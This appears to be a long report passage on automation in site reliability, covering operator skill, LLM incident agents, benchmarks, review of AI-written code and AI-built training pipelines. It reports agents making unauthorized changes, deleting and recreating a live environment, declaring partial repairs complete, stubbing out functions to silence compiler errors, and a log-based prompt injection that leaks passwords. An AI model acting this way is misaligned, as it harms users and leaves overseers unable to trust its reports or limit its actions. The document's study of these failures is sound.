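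Rotating on-call duty spreads experience. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) explains that an engineer who has seen a type of fault before can recognise its symptoms and go straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to investigate from first principles. But with only 20 incidents a year to share, a larger group gives each person less practice and a smaller one leaves the company dependent on a few people, so rotation has to be combined with rehearsal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, but mainly because people who supervise AI agents for long periods stop paying close attention.

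Automation would surprise operators less if it gave them better information. Nash writes that a good machine teammate, among other things, makes its status and intentions obvious and lets people redirect it. Software that removes faulty servers could show which server it will remove next, why, and how many it will remove before stopping, and let operators pause the process. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously and to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

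What the software reports also affects how well people perform. Reed describes a study, co-written by Woods, in which nurses worked with AI predictions. They performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance held up better when the AI explained what it saw and made no recommendation. An operations tool could likewise show the evidence first and withhold its conclusion until the engineer has formed one. Shell similarly requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to *Managing the Human Fallback*.

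The most direct way to preserve operators' skill is to leave some repairs to people. Suppose software repairs a fault in one minute and an engineer needs 20. If the team of eight handles one in 20 of the 380 automated incidents by hand, it gets 19 more incidents of practice a year, and faults last about six hours longer in total. Because these would be minor faults, the practice would be worthwhile if it made one serious outage somewhat shorter. No operator seems to have published a test of this. Companies may also do too little of it because, as *Managing the Human Fallback* points out, the employer pays for the practice but the worker can take the skill to another job.

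Reliability engineers still do repetitive manual work, known as toil. Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026) found that the share of their time spent on toil fell between 2020 and 2024 but rose in 2025. Most toil gives engineers little practice in diagnosis, so they can be busy and still be out of practice.

### Whether new skills replace the old ones

Many engineers reply that every generation loses skills it no longer needs. Few programmers today can write assembly language, the low-level code that compilers now produce for them, and software is no worse as a result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that evidence from earlier technologies mostly weighs against the fear of lost skill.

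Operators also report new abilities. In Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Zelesko says that moving to common platforms for releases, monitoring and incident response widened what a typical reliability engineer at Google knows and increased how many systems they can manage. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do. While 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work previously beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing AI agents. The survey relied on the developers' own accounts and did not test what they could do without AI.

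The comparison with compilers works only where people almost never have to take over, as programmers almost never have to repair a compiler's output. Operators still have to repair what automation cannot. The best AI agent scored 65% on the 20 realistic operations tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026). Even if people were needed only once in several years, their skill could still matter a lot in an outage like Microsoft's in November 2026.

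The disagreement is partly about whether unaided skill declines and partly about whether a decline affects outcomes. Ordinary work cannot settle either question, because a skilled engineer and an unskilled one may produce the same result with the same tools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) addressed this problem by linking 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, to the entrants of in-person competitions that forbid AI. The patterns fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice qualify for these competitions, while people who use it instead of practice do not.

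A large operator could run a stronger test by randomly choosing some teams to keep handling a share of routine incidents by hand while software handled all of them for the rest. After a year, every engineer would diagnose the same unfamiliar planted faults, some with the usual tools, some without them and some with tools that gave a wrong answer. If the fully automated teams did as well in all three conditions, the new skills would have replaced the old ones. If they did worse only without tools, the loss would matter to the extent that tools fail along with the system, as Roblox's monitoring did. If they also did worse when the tools were wrong, Bainbridge's worry would apply to everyday operations.

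To detect an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found, the trial would need about 30 engineers in each group. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation would take about 64 in each group. Both numbers would be higher if members of a team resemble each other. The operator should also analyse recent recruits separately, because veterans may keep their skills for years. A one-year trial of veterans alone could show no loss even if Bainbridge was right about the people who replace them.

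## Language models that diagnose and repair outages

Operators have begun to use language models as well as ordinary scripts to handle incidents. This is part of AIOps, the use of machine learning to detect, diagnose and repair operational failures, a practice older than language models. Like an engineer responding to an incident, AIOps software detects unusual measurements, groups the alerts, ranks recent changes as possible causes, diagnoses the fault and tries to repair it.

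### Detecting, grouping and ranking

A simple detector compares each new measurement with past ones:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new value, μ is the average of past values at the same hour, and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose a service normally fails 200 requests a minute with a standard deviation of 20. If it fails 290, z is 4.5, and a detector with a threshold of 3 raises an alert.

Faults are rare, so most of this detector's alerts are false. Suppose it checks 10,000 metrics every minute, or 14.4 million checks a day, and one check in 10,000 happens during a real fault. If normal values follow a bell curve and a fault raises a metric by five standard deviations, the results are:

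| Threshold | Faulty readings caught | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | about 19,400 | 7% |
| 4 | 84% | about 460 | 73% |

Real measurements include extreme values more often than a bell curve would, so the true number of false alerts would be higher. Engineers reduce false alerts by requiring several bad readings in a row and by alerting on what users experience instead of on every machine. This probably helps explain why so few alarms on Microsoft's traditional services were false.

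One fault can also set off hundreds of real alerts, because every service that calls a slow database becomes slow too. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports a claim by NeuBird AI, which sells an operations agent, that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day. One had a Slack channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. Grouping software merges alerts that start at about the same time on services that call each other. It often ranks the service furthest down the chain of calls as the most likely cause. If two unrelated faults coincide, the software may merge their alerts and hide one of the faults.

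The next step is to find the change responsible. Meta makes 100,000 configuration changes a day, so about 4,000 happen in the hour before an incident. Microsoft uses Gandalf to pick out the suspect rollouts. In 2024 Meta described a system that used rules based on facts such as who owns the affected code to cut thousands of changes to a few hundred. A version of Llama, Meta's language model, then ranked those in small batches. In tests on past investigations, the real cause was among its top five suggestions 42% of the time.

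Microsoft's RCACopilot, from the same year, used a language model to diagnose incidents. For each type of alert, engineers wrote a procedure that collected the relevant logs and measurements. The model compared these with past incidents and named the most likely category of cause. It was up to 77% accurate on a year of Microsoft incidents.

In both systems, engineers fixed the order of the steps in advance, but newer agents choose each step themselves. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published one team's account of HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that reads an alert, queries a tool and uses the result to pick the next query. If a program restarts, the agent might check the exit code, then the logs, then the processor load. The team's engineers had spent 15 to 20 minutes on this first look at every alert. Some of their programs had no central logs or traces, so the engineers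 wrote notes for the model listing which data existed where.

### An investigation at Kiro

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs the servers for Kiro, an AI programming tool from AWS, uses an agent to investigate production alarms. The agent runs on the same command-line program that AWS sells to customers, so the account is also an advertisement.

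A dispatcher program watches the ticket queue and starts one agent session for each ticket. The agent can read logs, release records and AWS accounts, but it cannot change anything in the accounts. This restriction is sensible, since AWS's Cost Explorer went down in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, and the team can require approval for the rest. Engineers have reviewed 107 playbooks, each for one situation. The agent loads only an index of them and opens a playbook when a ticket matches, because loading them all would fill its working memory with instructions for other alarms.

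At 2:33 AM on a Sunday, an alarm indicated that one AI model's responses were stopping midway. The agent checked whether the problem was real, measured it, classified it and tested competing explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds it posted a diagnosis, linking each claim to the query behind it. It reported that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug in production or capacity scaling.

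Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out all but two hypotheses. One called for escalating the problem and the other for fixing a bug, so the engineer on call still had to choose between them. The agent's triage was fast and useful, but it had not finished the root-cause analysis.

The other case in the account is more impressive. An alarm on a different model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent used request records to trace each error to a cell, which is a separate copy of the serving system, and found that 96.5% came from two cells. Checking whether the cells had unequal quotas then exposed a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not at night during an incident.

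The agent also learns from its work. When an engineer corrects it, the software stores the correction and gives it to every later session. The software also adds closed tickets to a searchable archive, and after a new kind of incident the agent drafts a playbook for engineers to review. At one point, when a session was interrupted, the software saved any pending text as a lesson, including raw ticket comments, and later sessions learned from it. The team added a validation step and a nightly clean-up. Cloudflare's bot file failed in a similar way, because a program wrote data automatically and other programs used it without checking it.

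The agent may also have a circular dependency. The team runs the path that carries every request from Kiro's command-line program to the models, and the agent uses that program. Unless the agent has a separate route to the models, a complete failure of that path would stop it too.

Two investigations selected from thousands of runs cannot show how often the agent is wrong. Vendors' summary figures have the same weakness. AWS says customers who tried its DevOps Agent before general release reported up to 75% lower mean time to recovery, but that is the best case, and mean time to recovery is an unreliable average anyway.

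### Tests on running systems

Benchmarks score every agent on the same faults. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems, set in demonstration applications such as a hotel-booking site and a social network, with simulated users. The agent has 30 minutes to investigate using metrics, logs and traces, write a diagnosis and repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven are right. The model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Other software checks whether the system has recovered.

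Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for operations work, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each attempted every problem three times, with and without "noise", meaning brief unrelated faults:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
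| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for every pair, with the lowest falling to 38.1%. All the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the noise they were investigating.

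Thirteen problems involved kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired these failures in 28% of runs, compared with 61% on problems taken from earlier benchmarks. Codex did so in 15%, compared with 58%. With noise, Claude Code's rate on the new failures was higher, at 49%, but the 28% and 49% figures each come from only 39 runs, so chance is a more likely explanation than any benefit from noise. The drop from old problems to new ones is too large and consistent to attribute to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

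In one of the new problems, a disk sometimes returned errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed checking the disk. Another problem was a metastable failure in which a service had a timeout of 50 milliseconds and allowed 30 retries, and a brief shortage of processor time at high load set off a retry storm. The agents could find the retry settings, but none identified both the settings and the resource limit that together kept the system stuck.

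*Incident-Arena* tested newer models on fewer but more realistic tasks. Its 20 tasks are built on two open-source business applications and a 45-service chat system modelled on Slack. The agent gets an hour and narrow permissions, and its repair must pass two checks. The outcome check requires the service to work normally under continuing traffic. The safety check restarts the service or triggers the fault again, then confirms that the repair has held, that protected data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside the task's scope.

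Ten combinations of model and software from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu ran 3,000 trials. GPT-6 Astra did best at its second-highest reasoning setting, passing 39 of 60 trials (65%), although the abstract gives 64.3%. Averaged over all settings, Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. The other seven passed between 26% and 39%. Three trials per task at each setting are too few to tell which of the top two is better. More reasoning helped little, raising the pass rate from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest among the eight combinations with five settings, while the cost more than doubled.

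The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. In 340 of the failures, the repair was correct but the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still draining. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent had moved a maintenance window to a time that was still unsafe, or had raised a limit too far after setting it correctly. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 trials and declared it complete in 549 of them.

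The agent passed 70% of trials in which it made no more changes after the full repair, compared with 53% of those in which it kept making changes. This does not prove that stopping helps, since an agent has more reason to continue when its repair isn't working. Human responders must also decide when to stop, and they too can mistake the end of an alarm for a recovery.

### Right answers without evidence

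A model can reach a correct diagnosis by guessing. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 754 faults on two demonstration shops and replayed the recordings so that every model investigated the same incident. For each fault, annotators listed the facts an investigator would have to establish to justify the diagnosis.

In one case, a currency service received no traffic because it required a label that its programs lacked. Kubernetes uses labels to match a service to its running programs. A complete investigation finds that the service has no programs behind it, then compares the labels it requires with the labels its programs have. An agent that reads only the service's settings can still name the right fault without checking the programs' labels.

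The eleven models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5.1. The best named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78% of cases on one shop and 68% on the other. GPT-5 was right in 68% of cases on each shop, but nearly half of its correct answers lacked complete evidence (33.1% and 29.4% of all cases).

Wang and colleagues examined 100 such runs from three models to check whether the annotators had missed valid routes to the answer. Only 5% had used a valid route. The agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source in 73% of the runs, and guessed from ambiguous evidence in 22%. Guessing works on a benchmark when a given symptom usually comes from the same fault, but it failed on the performance faults in the larger shop, where many services became slow at once. GPT-5 solved none of these faults, and the best model solved 29%. Newer models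 may investigate more thoroughly.

*CloudIR-Bench* gives models even less information. Eight models predicted the cause and the fix from only the title and symptom summary of public incident reports. Human graders checked 375 causes and 375 fixes predicted by GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. About 26% of each were right, and only seven causes matched the report precisely. An engineer with only the summary might do no better, but the study included no human comparison.

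Automatic scoring can give a wrong diagnosis a high score. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer stopped customers from uploading files. The model attributed the failure to "the backend service, API, or database" but still scored well, because the automatic measures are based on similar wording and its answer repeated the symptom. Studies that rely on these measures alone probably overstate how well models diagnose outages.

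### Repairs that do harm

A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a safe repair. When a database runs out of connections, for example, restarting it may clear the alarm but interrupt customers' transactions, and raising the limit may exhaust its memory. *Incident-Arena* found that in 448 of its 1,948 failed trials, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change.

It also cites three other tests from 2026 with similar results. In R2Act, which tests whether models can recover failed services, 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. When operations instructions left details open, coding agents took actions they weren't authorized to take in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. In DBA-Bench, the only one of these benchmarks that directly compares automated systems with people, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems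 on live databases, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. That result may not hold for tasks such as restarting a web server, because a bad database repair can destroy data.

Weak checks can hide unsafe repairs. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs is counted as solving 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, because restarting clears the alert even though the defect remains. An operator that rewards an agent for closing alerts would have the same problem.

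Attackers can also exploit agents that read logs. In conference slides on AI agents for incident response, Budichenko (2026) describes an attacker who gets an application to write a malicious instruction to its log. An agent investigating an incident reads the log, follows the instruction and leaks passwords. Read-only access prevents damage to the system but does not stop such a leak if the agent can read secrets and send messages.

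Many companies rely on a person's approval as the last safeguard, but Budichenko claims that people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. The risk grows when approval has to be fast. NeuBird's product acts as incident commander and calls on people when it needs their judgement. Stevens reports that the company's president says the product can find a security patch, build it and help to roll it out within seconds, subject to customers' approvals. That is too little time for anyone to review a patch or for a ten-minute canary to finish.

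### What the benchmarks leave out

The largest system in these tests has a few dozen services, while Meta had 18,500. An agent can read only a limited amount in one session, which is enough to inspect nearly every component of a small test system. Somarouthu reports that long investigations fail because they reach this limit before anything else goes wrong.

Real systems also have an unwritten history. An engineer may know that a strange timeout is there because of an outage three years ago, or which colleague to ask about it. Test systems lack this history, so some benchmarks supply written experience instead, with mixed results. When Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash examples of earlier diagnoses, its accuracy rose from 76% to 83% on the smaller shop but fell from 63% to 55% on the larger one.

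Benchmarks include only faults that somebody thought to test. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of 800 candidate faults because the symptoms were not stable or clear enough to diagnose. That is reasonable for a fair test, but it removes some of the cases that trouble engineers most. SREGym added faults that engineers already knew but earlier benchmarks had not included, and models scored much lower on them. They would probably score lower still on a failure that nobody has seen before.

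Most of these tests include a fault in every case, but many production alarms are false. Suppose an agent receives 100 tickets, of which 20 concern real faults. It diagnoses 70% of those correctly, as a good agent does on a benchmark, and names a wrong cause for the rest. If it also reports a cause for 40% of the false alarms, it produces 52 diagnoses, of which 38, or about three in four, are wrong. ORCA-bench, another diagnosis benchmark from 2026, includes 195 cases with no fault, but *Incident-Arena* has none.

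### Diagnoses that nobody follows

If an agent correctly diagnoses and repairs a fault and no engineer ever reads how it did so, users are as well off as if a person had done it. Operators already end many outages without understanding them. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the agents still repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their first diagnosis was wrong.

When engineers restart a program without knowing what was wrong with it, they normally investigate afterwards, which keeps their knowledge of the component current. If the agent also does the investigation, its archive grows and it can answer the next identical alarm faster, but no engineer learns anything. The team would notice the gap in its knowledge when the agent was wrong or unavailable, and by then its engineers might also be out of practice.

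Reading every diagnosis would use up much of the time the agent saves. A team could read the ones that involve a new kind of fault and a random sample of the rest. The evidence in a diagnosis is more useful than the conclusion. From the Kiro case, an engineer could learn that errors can concentrate in two cells and that a system Kiro depends on had a hidden bug. An engineer who saw the label "wrong service selector" without the comparison behind it would learn very little and have no way to check it.

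Engineers would also have to work out why testing missed the defect, why the alarm was late, and what made a risky change seem reasonable. A good postmortem covers all of this, whereas these benchmarks test only whether a model can identify which component failed and why. A team could check whether it is still learning by asking an engineer, a week after a repair, to explain the failure and predict which change would cause it again.

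## AI-written changes in production systems

A team's understanding of its own component can also weaken before anything fails, if AI writes the changes and nobody reads them closely. In the past at least two people usually knew each change, the engineer who wrote it and the colleague who reviewed it before it was merged. If an engineer now describes a task to an AI agent and a colleague approves the result after a glance, there may be nobody who knows how the new code works. The team still owns the component and has to repair it at night, but with less understanding of it.

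### More changes and less reading

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

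AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers in the same month as a baseline, and attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of which could be due to chance. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could also be due to chance. Large operators, with many long-lived systems, might therefore gain less.

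Human review did not keep up with the extra changes:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If the earlier share applied in early 2025, about 110 of every 1,000 pull requests had no human reviewer. For every 1,000 pull requests it produced then, the company now produces 3,100, and about 990 of those have no human reviewer.

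Public code repositories show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell both for pull requests with traces of AI and for those without. Reviewers looked at AI-written pull requests less often, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for it. The comparison is rough, because AI help that leaves no trace counts as human work.

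In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged AI-assisted pull requests received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. An operator would want closer scrutiny of these developers' changes, since they know the component least. Some of the projects may have had nobody else to review changes.

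### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

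Reverts are a narrow measure, though, because engineers undo a change only after they notice a fault and connect it to that change. Google's faulty quota code ran for two weeks before it caused an outage, and Microsoft's gateway fix ran for more than three months. The company studied also decides which pull requests to label as AI-written, and may have used AI for safer changes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times while feature pull requests grew 2.1 times, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. They did not measure outages, and concluded only that quality did not drop suddenly.

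Even if the failure rate per change stays the same, the number of failures rises with the number of changes. Suppose one change in 2,000 causes a 20-minute outage. A team that releases 1,000 changes a month loses 10 minutes a month on average. At 2,000 changes it loses 20 minutes, which is nearly all of the 21.6 minutes that a 99.95% target allows. To keep its original reliability, the team has to halve either the failure rate or the damage from each failure, for example by making the first stage of each release smaller.

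The defect rate measured for AI-written code depends on what kind of code the researchers examined, who counted the defects and how long they waited for defects to appear, so no single rate would settle how risky such code is. According to He and colleagues, earlier studies found that AI-written code adds complexity and technical debt, while a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help.

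### Two disputed episodes at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

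Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, had caused the interruption, not AI. It said the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action, that the interruption was brief, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

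Amazon and the newspaper agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region, that an AI tool was involved, and that someone had too much access. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Its reply does not mention the reported deletion or how long the interruption lasted. The newspaper's sources described another outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, a different AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although The Decoder reports that the company also said a second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

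The two explanations are compatible. If the newspaper's account is right, the engineer's broad role and the agent's plan were both contributing factors by Klein's test, since either a narrower role or a less drastic plan would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting something customers were using, and a company that gives an agent an engineer's permissions loses that informal safeguard.

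Amazon's online store had several outages within a week in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, which relies partly on the Financial Times, reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting described incidents with a "high blast radius" and linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note reportedly listed the use of AI tools whose safeguards were not yet fully established as a contributing factor. In one outage, which Amazon attributed to a faulty code release, customers could not see product details or complete purchases for six hours. A senior vice-president reportedly wrote that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes.

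According to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Amazon published its correction on 11 March. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval rules, and said the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims.

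Both sides accept that there were several outages, that Amazon discussed them at a weekly operations meeting, and that AI had some part in at least one. Amazon adds that its own systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Outsiders cannot tell whether AI-written code contributed to the other outages, because they have only press reports and Amazon's replies.

The wiki incident would not appear in any count of failures caused by AI-written code. The old page might have misled a person too, but the page shows when it was last edited and by whom, and an AI summary may leave that out.

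### Porting Bun in 11 days

Far larger AI-written changes can succeed if engineers have a good way to check them. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had more than half a million lines of code in the language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, had AI translate all of it into Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner is not a neutral source, since he now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

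Up to 64 instances of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, and the finished change added about a million lines. Several things checked the work:

- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed one group at a time.
- Two other Claude instances reviewed each file. A reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to look for faults. One reviewer found that the new code freed a piece of memory while another library was still using it, a fault that had compiled without complaint.
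- Bun's test suite was in TypeScript, so engineers could run the same tests on both versions. On Debian Linux it had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the change once all the tests passed on six platforms.
- Sumner read much of the code himself, though not all of it, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies.

When agents went wrong, Sumner usually changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point the agents removed compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it.

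### Faults found after the merge

By July, Sumner's team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun called a function inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the call in every build, but the Rust assertion the agents chose omits it from release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds and broke for users. A faithful translation can also carry over bad practices. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* quotes Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, criticising Bun's old code for "abuse of assertions".

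Outsiders also found problems. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a report, filed within days of the merge, that code marked as safe could leave references to memory that was no longer valid, which Rust is supposed to make impossible in safe code. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026) says that in the same week the developers added Miri, a tool that detects such errors, and fixed several. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* said that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted, which does not answer the claim that some were altered.

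Other evidence favours the port. Prisma, which ran Bun in production, tested a memory leak on both versions. The old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new one stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096. Anthropic's own Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy. The new code had therefore run on many people's machines for two months before the stable release on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). An update on 10 October fixed 166 issues, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, does not say how many came from the port.

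Nineteen faults in a million lines is about one per 53,000 lines, but this is not a reliable defect rate for AI-written code. Sumner counted the faults six weeks before the stable release, so the total excludes any found later. A translation is also unusually easy to check because the old program defines the right answer. Most changes to a cloud service add new behaviour, and if an agent writes both the feature and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Bun is also a single program, so its tests would not show how thousands of services behave together under load.

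The port did little damage to local understanding, because the agents translated file by file and kept the structure. Sumner says that anyone who understood the old code understands the new. The work since then may test that understanding more. Piirainen reports that in the month before the August release, a bot made about 15,800 commits (saved changes) to Bun and Sumner made 790, and that more than 5,000 pull requests were open. He quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

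### Whether people should approve each change

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in a 2026 interview with The Register against relying on human approval, a common safeguard against these risks. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent". He said people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do well at first, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that he compared them to hospital staff, who jump at every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones. Brandwine would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it.

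Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, so a log records that it acted on behalf of a named person, who remains responsible for the result. Narrow permissions, automatic limits and complete records replace the person who approves each step. He also described agents that fixate on one destructive route, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. He said that explaining in the agent's instructions why this would cause an outage worked much better than just forbidding it.

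Hembree notes that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, which customers can use more heavily if nobody has to approve each action. Brandwine's claim about attention is still plausible, and it fits Bainbridge's observation that people cannot watch an uneventful display for long. The accountability part of his proposal is weaker. A company would know whom to ask after an outage, but that person would still have to repair code they have never read. If engineers expect punishment for what their agents do, they may also report less, which blameless postmortems are meant to prevent.

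Approval works better when reviewers see fewer requests and a larger share of them are harmful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would do damage. The reviewer sees one harmful request every ten days, among about 2,000 harmless ones. If the agent has to ask only before the 2% of actions that delete or replace something, and these include all the harmful ones, the reviewer sees four requests a day, and one in 40 is harmful. Amazon's response to the Cost Explorer failure is consistent with this, since peer review of production access covers far fewer decisions than approval of every command.

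Reviewing code differs from approving commands. Code review spreads knowledge as well as finding defects, as He and colleagues note, and if AI wrote the code, review may be the only time an engineer reads it. AI reviewers find real faults, as they did in Bun, but their reviews don't inform engineers about the code. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the author when both are the same model. AI reviewers missed all 19 of Bun's known regressions.

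Developers still have time for careful review at the volumes He and colleagues measured. At about 44 pull requests a month per developer and half an hour to read each one, review would take 22 hours a month, about a seventh of a developer's working time. If AI raised output another tenfold, nobody could read everything. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer, set targets for how thoroughly people review the rest, and keep track of which code people no longer read. A large operator could reserve human review for changes to error handling, permissions, retries and anything that deletes data, since faults there have caused many of the worst outages.

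## Whether the same methods are enough for AI-built training pipelines

AI companies now use their own models to write much of the software that trains new ones. A training pipeline is the series of programs that turns raw data into a finished model, and it is AI-built if AI systems wrote or changed some of those programs. The programs first collect and filter text, then train the model to predict that text by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, on thousands of chips at once. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, then test the finished model and release it.

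### How much of AI development AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged the results.

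Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

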